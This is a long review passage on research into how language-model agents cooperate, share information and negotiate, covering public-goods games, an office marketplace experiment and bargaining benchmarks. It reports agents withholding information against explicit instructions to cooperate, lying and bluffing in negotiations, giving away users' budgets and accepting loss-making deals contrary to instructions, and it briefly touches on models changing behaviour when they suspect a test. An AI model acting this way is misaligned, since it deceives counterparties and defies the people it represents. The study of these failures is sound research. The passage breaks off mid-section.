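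A model can also cooperate at a high rate regardless of whether cooperation is worthwhile. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can put some of them into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys all their remaining units with probability *p*.

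If every player contributes an equal share, each is left with 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect 40(1 − *p*). Contributing is therefore better for the group only when *p* is above one half. At a risk of 10 per cent, players who all contribute keep 20 each instead of an expected 36.

Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, when contributing had no benefit. Several models could identify the better option when asked, but their contributions hardly changed. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own payoff mattered, most contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a fair share at high risk.

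These habits worked well among copies of the same model but less well with other partners. When scripted partners contributed so little that the group could never reach its target, or so much that it would reach the target anyway, the best option was to contribute nothing, but no model did. In groups that mixed two models, a single agent that contributed less than its share in the last round often caused the group to miss the target, because the others had contributed exactly their share.

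None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Huynh and colleagues chose models that firms might run in large numbers, so their results are more useful for predicting how cheap agents behave than for judging what the most capable ones can do.

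## Do models lack the skill to cooperate or the inclination?

An agent that fails to pass on useful information may not have noticed that a partner needs it, or it may have noticed and kept quiet. The partner goes without the information either way, but the remedies differ. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines cooperativeness as a propensity to prefer joint outcomes and competitiveness as a propensity to prefer an advantage over others. An agent can have both propensities, like a player in a team sport.

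An agent that defects in a social dilemma may be able to cooperate but selfish, so its defection doesn't show whether it lacks the skill or the inclination. One way to tell is to change the agent's reward and keep its task the same. If it then cooperates, it already had the skill.

### Sharing that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut removed the dilemma in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, where ten agents, all copies of one model, work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The agents start with different parts of a set of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. The agent can look up who holds a piece, ask for it, and submit the task once it has all four. A finished task earns $10,000.

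Sending a piece is free, and the sender keeps a copy. An agent's revenue depends only on the tasks it submits, so answering a request doesn't change that revenue. Every agent is instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole system by cooperating with the others.

An agent's best policy is to ask for everything it needs, send everything others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it's ready. An agent can ask in one round and submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in total. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204 because, as information spread, agents sometimes already had a piece that a new task required.

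No model matched the program. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 161 tasks, or 79 per cent of perfect play. OpenAI's o3 finished only 34, a third as many as o3-mini, a weaker model from the same company.

### Automating half of the exchange

To find out what went wrong, Yadav and colleagues automated each half of the exchange in turn. In one version, the software asked for every missing piece on the agents' behalf. The agents only had to answer requests and submit tasks, so being bad at asking no longer held them back. In the other, the software answered every request truthfully, so agents couldn't withhold anything and only had to ask and submit.

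The table shows output as a percentage of perfect play.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

When answers were automated, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it understood the tasks and knew how to ask for what it needed. When requests were automated instead, it reached only 15 per cent, which points to a failure to share. It answered 62 per cent of requests truthfully in that version, but each task needs four pieces of information. If each piece had a 62 per cent chance of arriving, all four would arrive only 15 per cent of the time (0.62⁴). The calculation is rough, since a missing piece could still arrive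 in a later round, but it shows how moderate withholding can prevent most tasks from being completed.

GPT-4.1-mini lacked skill. Its output reached only 14 per cent even when the software answered all its requests. When nothing was automated, it answered 77 per cent of requests, more than o3 did, but submitted only 11 per cent of the tasks it had every piece for. Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to share but bad at asking, so its output rose from 31 to 86 per cent when the software made its requests for it.

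The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also classify as unwilling. Both did much worse when requests were automated than when nothing was. An agent that is only unwilling to share has no obvious reason to share less when software makes the requests. The software repeated its requests every round, and these models may have struggled to handle so many, which would be a failure of skill. The diagnosis is firmer for o3, whose result hardly changed between the two versions. But with requests automated, o3 also left more than half of its ready tasks unsubmitted, so withholding can't explain the whole shortfall.

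### What the agents wrote down

The agents had to write private thoughts alongside their actions. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these thoughts for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3 per cent of o3's thoughts, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one example, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", while Gemini planned to answer requests first to build goodwill.

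Bargaining may make some sense here for a selfish agent, which could hope to get more from its partners over 20 rounds by making them send first. But it went against the instruction to maximise the group's revenue, and it worked badly among ten agents that were all inclined to wait. Each o3 agent finished between three and four tasks on average, compared with about 20 under perfect play.

Some of the withholding may have happened because models thought that sending information meant losing it. In another example, o3 decided to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although senders keep their copies. The instructions describe sending as a way to "transfer" information, which an agent could take to mean giving it away.

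Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may justify a choice without having caused it. A search for phrases can also miss unwillingness that an agent expresses in other words or doesn't express at all. The evidence of deliberate withholding is strong for o3, weaker for GPT-5-mini and almost absent for o3-mini, where only 0.1 per cent of thoughts contained the phrases.

### Three remedies

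The researchers then tested three changes separately. In the first, they kept the general request to cooperate and added explicit instructions to ask for what you need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as you can. In the second, they paid agents $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece truthfully sent. In the third, they hid the other agents' revenue, public system messages, and each agent's own earlier thoughts.

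| Model | Tasks finished before | Explicit steps (% change) | Payment (% change) | Less visible (% change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | +6 | −5 | −15 |
| o3-mini | 103 | +25 | +20 | +29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | +78 | +47 | +26 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | +99 | +75 | +49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | +21 | +10 | +4 |
| o3 | 34 | +83 | +191 | +22 |
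| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | +64 | +20 | +114 |

The 191 per cent gain o3 made from the payment is the best evidence that it lacked the inclination to cooperate, because a payment doesn't show an agent how to share. Even so, o3 finished only 100 tasks, about half as many as perfect play would complete. GPT-4.1-mini gained about two tasks from the payment. Hiding information raised its output from 12 tasks to only 25.

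In the plain-language summary on the conference's website, Yadav and colleagues propose clear steps for models that struggle to act and small rewards for those that hold back. But GPT-5-mini, which supposedly holds back, gained more from explicit steps than from rewards. One of those steps was to send what others requested, so the instructions addressed inclination as well as skill. A model may also treat a specific instruction such as "send the information" as more binding than a general one to "cooperate".

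Hiding information helped some models, but it's hard to know why, since the researchers removed three things at once. They suggest that seeing other agents' revenue made some models competitive. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with the information hidden, but its results varied so much between runs that this could be chance.

The ranking of models stayed broadly similar when the researchers ran the simulation for 10 or 30 rounds. At 30 rounds, o3 achieved about a quarter of what perfect play would. But these results come from one simulated office in which every agent worked with copies of itself, and all eight models date from 2025.

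### Evidence from newer models

The strongest models now do well at getting information from a teammate. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in small teams. In one group of tasks, a teammate has the deciding fact but doesn't realise it matters, so the model has to keep asking. Five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, passed 88 per cent of these tasks on average, compared with 30 per cent for seven open-weight models.

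Wu and colleagues scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone with all the facts, so a model that failed in a team didn't fail because the problem itself was too hard. But a model that never asks may not have thought to ask, or may not have bothered. These tests are also about asking, whereas o3 failed mainly at answering. Across all eight kinds of teamwork in the study, general ability predicted much of a model's score, although models of nearly equal ability differed by up to 11 points.

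Communication also involves several skills. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) found that agents can fail to select the relevant evidence, or to use it correctly, even when their messages contain enough information for a good decision. *CooperBench* attributes the failures of its paired coding agents to poor communication, broken commitments and wrong expectations about the partner's actions, and describes all three as capability gaps. But the outcome alone doesn't show whether an agent that broke a promise lost track of it or never meant to keep it.

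*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) separated understanding from willingness more cleanly. An agent could either earn 0.35 by answering an easy question or pay to check for a hidden danger in its partner's case. Checking led to a team success worth 1, of which the agent received a known share. If checking cost 0.10, the agent gained by checking only if its share exceeded 0.45, the sum of that cost and the 0.35 it gave up, although the team as a whole always gained.

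All five models that Malenfant tested this way correctly identified which choice gave them the higher payoff at least 99.7 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own payoff closely and never checked when doing so would leave it slightly worse off. When checking would lower the agent's own payoff, Claude Opus 4.8 still checked 46 per cent of the time and Fable 5 did so 98 per cent of the time. Some of their explanations acknowledged the loss and gave priority to the partner's safety. These models clearly differed in inclination rather than skill. Whether Sol's behaviour is a fault depends on what its owner wants, since it pursued the payoff it had been given.

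But Fable 5 was much less helpful in the full game, where two agents had to check each other's cases, post warnings and act on them. It checked only 56 per cent of the time when checking was free and 6 per cent when it cost 0.15, and its teams never succeeded. A model's inclination to help in one setting may therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour in a closely related one.

Users can also change a model's inclination. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) tested models on ten imaginary local disputes, on subjects such as bike lanes and water restrictions. Two Claude models got full marks when asked to propose a fair compromise. But when a user asked for the sharpest possible case for one side, with only brief caveats, models gave less weight to opponents' concerns. Scores for preserving dissent fell by an average of 1.67 points on a five-point scale across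 seven models. GPT-5.4's score fell from 5.0 to 3.2, and a short instruction to keep opposing concerns in view raised it to 4.4. The study was a small pilot and a Claude model did most of the scoring, but the results suggest that the models had the skill to represent opposing concerns and used it less when the user asked for one-sided advocacy.

### The Concordia contest

Cooperating with unfamiliar partners is harder because an agent has to work out what they want and which conventions they follow. The Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024 tested how well agents do this. Its organisers wanted to measure cooperative intelligence, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* (2024) defines as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare" across different environments and partners. This definition includes both skill and concern for social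 welfare, so a low score could reflect a lack of either.

Concordia is software for running stories in which language models play the characters. Another model, the game master, decides what happens as a result of their actions. The contest had five mixed-motive stories:

- friends with different tastes choose a pub;
- merchants haggle over fruit;
- workers decide whether to strike for higher wages;
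- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders;
- contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 25 teams entered agents. Every team wrote software around the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so none could win by using a better model. The teams practised on public versions of the scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new versions with different settings and partners.

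In some tests, the submitted agent controlled most of the characters, and a few outsiders joined them. When the outsiders were uncooperative, these tests showed whether cooperation could survive their presence. In other tests, the submitted agent joined an existing group and had to adapt to its habits.

The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did clearly better than a ready-made "rational agent" that the organisers used for comparison. The agent that won the final round looked for common ground among the other characters while considering its own expected profit.

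Before the contest, the organisers labelled each story with the skills it seemed to require. Agents scored lower on stories labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these labels lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the rational agent mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

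The organisers labelled the stories in advance, so they could not fit the labels to the results. But with eight labels spread over five stories, the labels overlap a great deal. For instance, every story except haggling had the persuasion label, so persuasion may seem difficult partly because haggling was easier.

The contest didn't separate skill from inclination either. Smith and colleagues reviewed the agents' behaviour and found that some became distracted or lost track of their goals, and others made selfish decisions. Several participants said that their agents had done much better on the practice stories, which suggests that they had tailored the agents too closely to those stories. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced meaningless output. It was a small model even by 2024 standards, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

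### Matching the remedy to the failure

An agent that lacks skill needs clearer procedures, software that does the difficult part, or practice. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), for example, rewards agents for messages that help a teammate find the right answer. General advice about teamwork is less reliable. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave agents guidance based on research into human teams. With this guidance, Claude 4.6 Sonnet accepted more offers in one version of a trading game but earned 258 instead of 335.

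If an agent lacks the inclination to cooperate, the options are to change its instructions, its training, or its reward (through a payment or a contract). Further training in communication could backfire, because an agent that uses information as leverage may get better at doing so. Developers also need to measure inclination directly. Affonso argues that training gives models strategic habits that neither the developer nor the firm using the model chose, and that capability tests won't reveal them.

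Payments can distort behaviour. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was paid to share information, it sent 126 pieces of information for every 100 requests. The software ignored duplicates, but a real company would need a way to check that the information it paid for was true and useful.

Within one firm, the payment could be points that cost nothing. Between firms it would probably have to be money, and paying the wrong agents would be expensive. If each finished task in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues required four paid pieces, paying o3 would cost $400,000 and bring in about $656,000 in extra revenue. Paying Gemini 2.5 Pro would cost about $651,000 and bring in only $18,000 in extra revenue, because it was already willing to share.

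## Do current models bargain well?

Current models nearly always reach a deal when one is possible, and the strongest models capture most of the available value. The split between the parties is less predictable, and people with weaker agents tend to get worse terms.

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than 100. The buyer would also pay 15 extra for early delivery, which would cost the seller 5.

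| Result | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 95 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Price of 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Price of 88 with early delivery | 23 | 27 | 50 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A sale at 95 creates the same total value as a sale at 80 but splits it differently. Adding early delivery creates more value, so both sides can do better than they would at 80. A model could close every sale without finding the best deal, or find it and give the other side nearly all of the gain.

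In December 2026, Yale University announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The analysis examines which model comes out ahead and why, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), but the announcement named neither the models nor the winner. Coming out ahead also reflects only how the negotiators split the value of a deal.

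### Reaching a deal and creating value

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study led from Yale, also measured joint value. It ran more than 25,000 negotiations between language models and compared the results with those of students finishing an MBA negotiation course. In one exercise, two parties settled the terms of a job offer without knowing how much the other valued each term. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself. Some versions had extra software that made the model plan each round and keep notes on what the other side seemed to want. The table shows average joint value as a percentage of the maximum.

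| Negotiators | Without extra software | With extra software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| MBA students | 87.4 | – |
| Grok 3 | 85.4 | 96.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4 | 86.0 |

Without the software, GPT-5 did significantly better than the students, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse. With the software, no model did significantly worse than the students, although only 23 pairs of students took part in this exercise.

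Zhu and colleagues nevertheless count Claude Opus 4.5 among the leading models in negotiations over several issues between different models, scored by the share each model won. The exercises differed, but the contrast suggests that a model can be good at winning a share of the total and mediocre at enlarging it.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a buyer and a seller who had to agree on a quantity and a payment within ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high or low. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. This table covers the main set, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

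| Models | Deals reached (%) | Share of possible value created (%) | Negotiations ending in a loss for one side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's strongest | 100.0 | 98.9 | 0.0 |
| Middle | 99.9 | 96.4 | 0.6 |
| Weakest | 96.8 | 91.0 | 19.2 |

The weakest models often reached a deal, but in almost a fifth of their negotiations, one agent accepted a contract that lost its owner money, despite instructions to reject such contracts. A firm using a cheap model would need separate software to check the profit on every deal.

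The models were also slow, taking an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational negotiators. If a deal lost value with each round, as described in the instructions, the delay would lose 21 to 34 per cent of the possible value. But a round between two software agents takes seconds, so the real loss could be negligible unless a person has to approve each offer.

High deal rates are less impressive when a profitable deal always exists and both sides know it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over groceries such as rice and soap, and between 97.5 and 100 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal. However, the seller's minimum always came from the lower half of a price range and the buyer's maximum from the upper half, so the midpoint was always acceptable to both. It was as if both sides in the bicycle sale knew from the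 start that they could agree on 80. That removes much of the uncertainty that can keep even rational parties from agreeing.

A good negotiator must also recognise when there is no deal to make. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a sale that couldn't benefit both sides, and excluded models that didn't reliably walk away. This was one of the steps that cut 326 candidate models to 13, so the models in their results are probably better than most at refusing bad deals.

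Agents can know what the other side wants and still fail to find a better deal. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, 2026) gave agents information about their partners' preferences in negotiations over several issues. The agents understood the preferences accurately and early, but often made concessions without asking for something they valued in return. Opening offers largely determined the final agreement. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual turns look more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

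### Who gets the larger share

In Liang and Xu's tests, the split was more closely related to which company developed the model than to the model's general ability. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the value with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. In the bicycle sale, those shares would mean prices of 84, 80 and 72.

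When the companies' strongest models bargained with one another, Gemini 3 Pro won 67 per cent of the value as a buyer, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent as a seller. Qwen3-Max could still find good deals, since it created 98.7 per cent of the possible value when it bargained with itself.

Ability mattered more between models from the same company. When GPT-5.2 bargained with the weaker GPT-5-mini, switching which model was the seller moved the split by about 17 percentage points. In the bicycle sale, that would change the price by about 7.

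### What happens to people with weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of unequal agents with real people and real goods. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each to spend in an office marketplace. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, then their agents traded without consulting them again. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

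Anthropic ran the market four times, and only one run was real. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. People completed about two more deals on average when Opus represented them. Across the four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences were about 13 and 12 per cent of the average price, which was $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

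Another experiment found a smaller disadvantage. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more than they would have with equally capable ones. Liang and Xu's results suggest that the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on whose models are bargaining.

The people represented by Haiku in Project Deal hardly noticed their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real preference.

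These people also had better information than most customers would, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs. In an ordinary market, the owner of the bicycle would see the $38 and never learn about the $65. Repeated small losses could add up without giving anyone a reason to complain or buy a better agent.

In Project Deal, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on prices, so better instructions may not make up for a weaker model. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices.

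In the study by Liang and Xu, instructions had a much larger effect when they specified how fast a deal lost value for each side. These settings accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in the split. If a buyer's gain shrinks to 40 per cent of its value each round, a gain of 20 now is worth 8 in the next round, so accepting a poor offer may be sensible.

The two results are compatible if tone matters less than the offers an agent is willing to make. An instruction to be tough may change only the tone, while an asking price or a cost of waiting changes the offers. However, Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each was, and an owner who only instructed an agent to act patient might not convince the other side.

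An agent can also bargain competently but misjudge what the person it represents wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to exchange and told Claude about their tastes in a five-minute chat. When asked which of two books a person would prefer, their agent agreed with them 61 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Most of the market's shortfall came from missing information about the participants rather than from poor trading. When Anthropic repeated the trading with different models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

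### Bluffing, revealing limits and giving way

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested whether agents could profit from private information. A buyer and a seller negotiated for up to six rounds. In each round, both sent a message and named a price at the same time, and they had a deal once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. In some versions, one agent knew both sides' limits and the other knew only the range its opponent's limit came from.

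The less-informed side got between 58 and 70 per cent of the value with every model, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, although theory predicts that the better-informed side will usually get more. The less-informed agents opened with a price beyond their opponent's true limit about two thirds of the time, and their ignorance seems to have worked as a commitment to a tough position. The better-informed agents made softer opening offers and conceded more. Each agent faced a copy of itself, so the result might change against a different model.

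The informed agents also bluffed, but gained little from it. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty on a scale where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true claims, and 4 meant helping the opponent even against the agent's own interest. The agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one negotiation over rice, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a minimum of $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". In another negotiation, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum about $1 above its real one. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the results similarly but more often classed misleading claims as lies.

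Zhu and colleagues report lie rates of about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but much lower rates for xAI's Grok models. Grok 4 also created significantly more joint value than the students, so frequent lying doesn't seem necessary for good results.

Some agents reveal or ignore their users' limits. In Project Deal, one buyer's agent announced that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle before anyone had named a price, though it paid only $65. Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal* describes a study in which users with high budgets paid 10 per cent more for the same products than users with low budgets, which may be because the agents' behaviour gave the budgets away. In an example from Stanford HAI, an agent whose user hoped to spend $500 on a phone agreed to pay $900.

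### Does hard bargaining count as cooperative?

A hard bargainer who always gets a deal moves value from one side to the other without reducing the total. But tough demands make failure more likely, and a selfish agent may make them anyway, like the defendant who makes the low offer in the lawsuit example. Suppose the bicycle's seller can either get 80 for certain or demand 95 with a 60 per cent chance of success. Demanding 95 raises the seller's expected gain from 20 to 21, but cuts the buyer's from 20 to 3 and the expected joint value from 40 to 24.

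Miceli-Barone and colleagues found a similar loss when they trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to maximise its own gains. In one version, the trained seller raised prices so much that the average deal cost the untrained buyer more than its limit. When the model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, it closed fewer deals, and joint value fell by up to 14 per cent of the amount available. The trained sellers also became less honest, although the researchers never rewarded deception.

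But an agent can be soft without being cooperative. If it gives way whenever someone pushes, it is a poor representative and rewards others for pushing. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found, in a contest of more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, that warm agents did better on every main measure, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. MIT Sloan describes a successful entry, Therapist 2.0, that combined warmth with dominance. Its instructions put rapport above everything else, but also told it to use what it learned to "get every drop of value" from the deal.

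Hard bargaining therefore counts against cooperative intelligence when it relies on deception or puts a good deal at risk, but not when an agent merely refuses a bad offer. Human professionals face the same tension. According to Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before sending its own agents into such negotiations.

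### Threats and costly breakdown

In the experiments by Liang and Xu, Zhu and colleagues, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the worst an agent could do to its opponent was walk away. Liang and Xu also assumed that neither side had another customer or supplier, so they didn't test whether an agent could use a better alternative as leverage. *LLM Rationalis?* varied the balance of power between negotiators. The four models it tested tended to start from extreme positions and stick to fixed targets however much leverage they had, whereas people adapted. Such an agent might keep making demands even when it is in the weaker position, which is more dangerous when the other side can do harm.

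These three studies also did little to test whether agents keep their promises, because a negotiation ended once the agents agreed, and they didn't have to deliver anything later or deal with the same opponent again. The earlier experiments on contracts, where agents broke longer agreements when it suited them, are better evidence on this.

Threats would also make the usual scores misleading. Suppose the bicycle's buyer threatens to post a false review that would cost the seller 30. A seller who believes the threat would accept any price above 30, even though the bicycle is worth 60 to them. At a price of 35, the buyer gains 65 and the seller loses 25. The joint value is still 40, so an agent that gave in to every such threat would get perfect scores for reaching deals and creating value.

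## Do results from simple games hold for deployed agents?

Anthropic's office marketplace tested agents with real people and real goods, but most evidence on cooperation comes from games with a few labelled options and known payoffs. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025), Cecilia Tilli argues that cooperation in such games is a poor reason to expect cooperation in the real world. She accepts that the games illustrate real problems but doubts that they are good tests of how advanced agents will behave.

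### Why a game can mislead

One problem is that simple games give an agent information that it would mostly have to work out for itself in deployment. In a prisoner's dilemma, it is told who else is involved, what each side can do and what every outcome is worth. A deployed agent may not notice that its choice affects anyone else. Fable 5, for instance, was much less helpful in Malenfant's full game than when its only decision was whether to check a partner's case. In more complex games, however, a failure may reflect weak reasoning instead of unwillingness to cooperate.

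Changing the language or the size of the payoffs can change how models play, even when the strategic problem stays the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that rescaling the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma changed how often models cooperated, although it leaves each player's best choice unchanged. The effect varied by model and language. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation in the same public goods game collapsed faster in Vietnamese than in English.

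Models have also read about the classic games in training. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) tested a model that always found the equilibrium in classic games. In unnamed tables of random payoffs, it found the equilibrium 34 per cent of the time when each player had two options, 18 per cent with three and 2 per cent with five. Solved examples lowered its success on the smallest tables to 10 per cent. The model seems to have memorised the answers to classic games without learning how to calculate them.

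Some models may cooperate only because they are poor strategists. Most of the models Huynh and colleagues tested paid to prevent a disaster even when there was no risk of one. If an agent cooperates because it hasn't seen how to gain by defecting, a more capable version may stop cooperating. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined one strategic weakness, the failure to act on one's own beliefs. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 mini what it expected its opponent to do, calculated the best reply, and compared that reply's payoff with the payoff from the model's actual choice. The gap was closing in games with two options per player, but it reopened with three.

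This objection is weaker than it was. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's and Google's models were competitive in every version of a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Poor strategy also can't explain Claude Opus 4.8's behavior in Malenfant's experiments, where it could identify the more profitable choice but often gave it up to protect a partner.

Finally, a model may cooperate in a bare prisoner's dilemma because it guesses that someone is testing its character, a reason it wouldn't have when negotiating with a supplier. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in the written reasoning of ten models playing games presented as realistic stories. A judge model found signs in only 0.34 per cent of samples that a model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour. The true rate could be higher, since a model needn't write down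 its suspicions, and it could also be higher in games with bare payoffs, which look more like tests than stories do.

### Measuring one property at a time

Tilli instead proposes breaking cooperation into separate properties. Researchers would measure how far an agent has each property and, in other experiments, how that property affects what happens when agents interact. They could test each property with many tasks, so that odd wording in one task mattered less. Some tasks could look like ordinary work.

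Her list of properties came from a workshop at a 2025 research retreat and has five groups.

| Group | Examples of properties |
|---|---|
| Basic motives | Altruism, spite, patience |
| Understanding oneself and others | Predicting other agents, judging whom to trust |
| Communication and commitment | Keeping promises, protecting private information, coercion |
| Norms | Recognising and following norms, punishing violations |
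| Strategy | Pursuing goals consistently, finding Pareto improvements, resisting exploitation |

The list includes coercion and deception because they affect outcomes. Tilli makes no claim that the properties are desirable.

The method could be used to test trustworthiness, which Tilli describes as keeping commitments even when this is to the agent's disadvantage, and avoiding commitments that the agent may be unable to keep. For example, researchers could test whether an agent that has promised a delivery slot to one customer keeps its promise when a second customer offers more. They could repeat the test with offers 5, 20 and 100 per cent higher, with and without a chance that the first customer would complain, and in businesses other than delivery. They would also ask the agent what it had promised, because if it broke the promise after forgetting it, the agent's memory would need improving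 rather than its motives.

Researchers would then work out what the result means for those who deal with the agent. If a customer gains 20 when the agent keeps a promise and loses 30 when it breaks one, dealing with it is worthwhile only if it keeps more than 60 per cent of its promises. An agent might keep that many when the rival offer is 5 per cent higher but not when it is double. Researchers could put such agents in a simulated market to check whether customers fare as predicted.

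The method depends on having the right list. Tilli acknowledges that earlier results might become obsolete if the list left out or misdefined an important property, and she recommends simulations as a check. The list doesn't cover how alike agents are, which one of Anthropic's experiments suggests may be an omission. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Testing one agent alone wouldn't reveal how alike the agents are. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later version of Tilli's argument for the machine-learning conference ICLR, adds properties that appear only in relation to other agents.

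Tilli also expects current models' motives to be a poor guide to those of future agents, because current motives come mainly from training to be helpful and harmless. This is a problem for measuring models' properties as well as for studying their behavior in games.

### Do games predict how well teams work?

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested whether models' behaviour in games predicts anything outside them, which would suggest that the behaviour is meaningful. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and had each play six economic games. In one, the weakest-link game, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and receive twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own. If everyone chooses 10, everyone gets 10. If one player chooses 0 instead, the others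 each lose 10.

The researchers then had copies of each model work together on scientific reports about subjects such as changes in animal populations. Four small teams prepared the data, built a statistical model, evaluated it and wrote the report, using a shared budget. An AI judge scored each report for accuracy, quality and completeness.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that behaviour in the games "robustly" predicts how well the teams perform. Their main analysis of the reports covers 34 models, and a fuller one in the appendix covers 41. The table shows how many points out of 100 each score changed when a model was one standard deviation higher on each behaviour, which is roughly a typical difference between models. The first figure is from the main analysis and the second is from the appendix.

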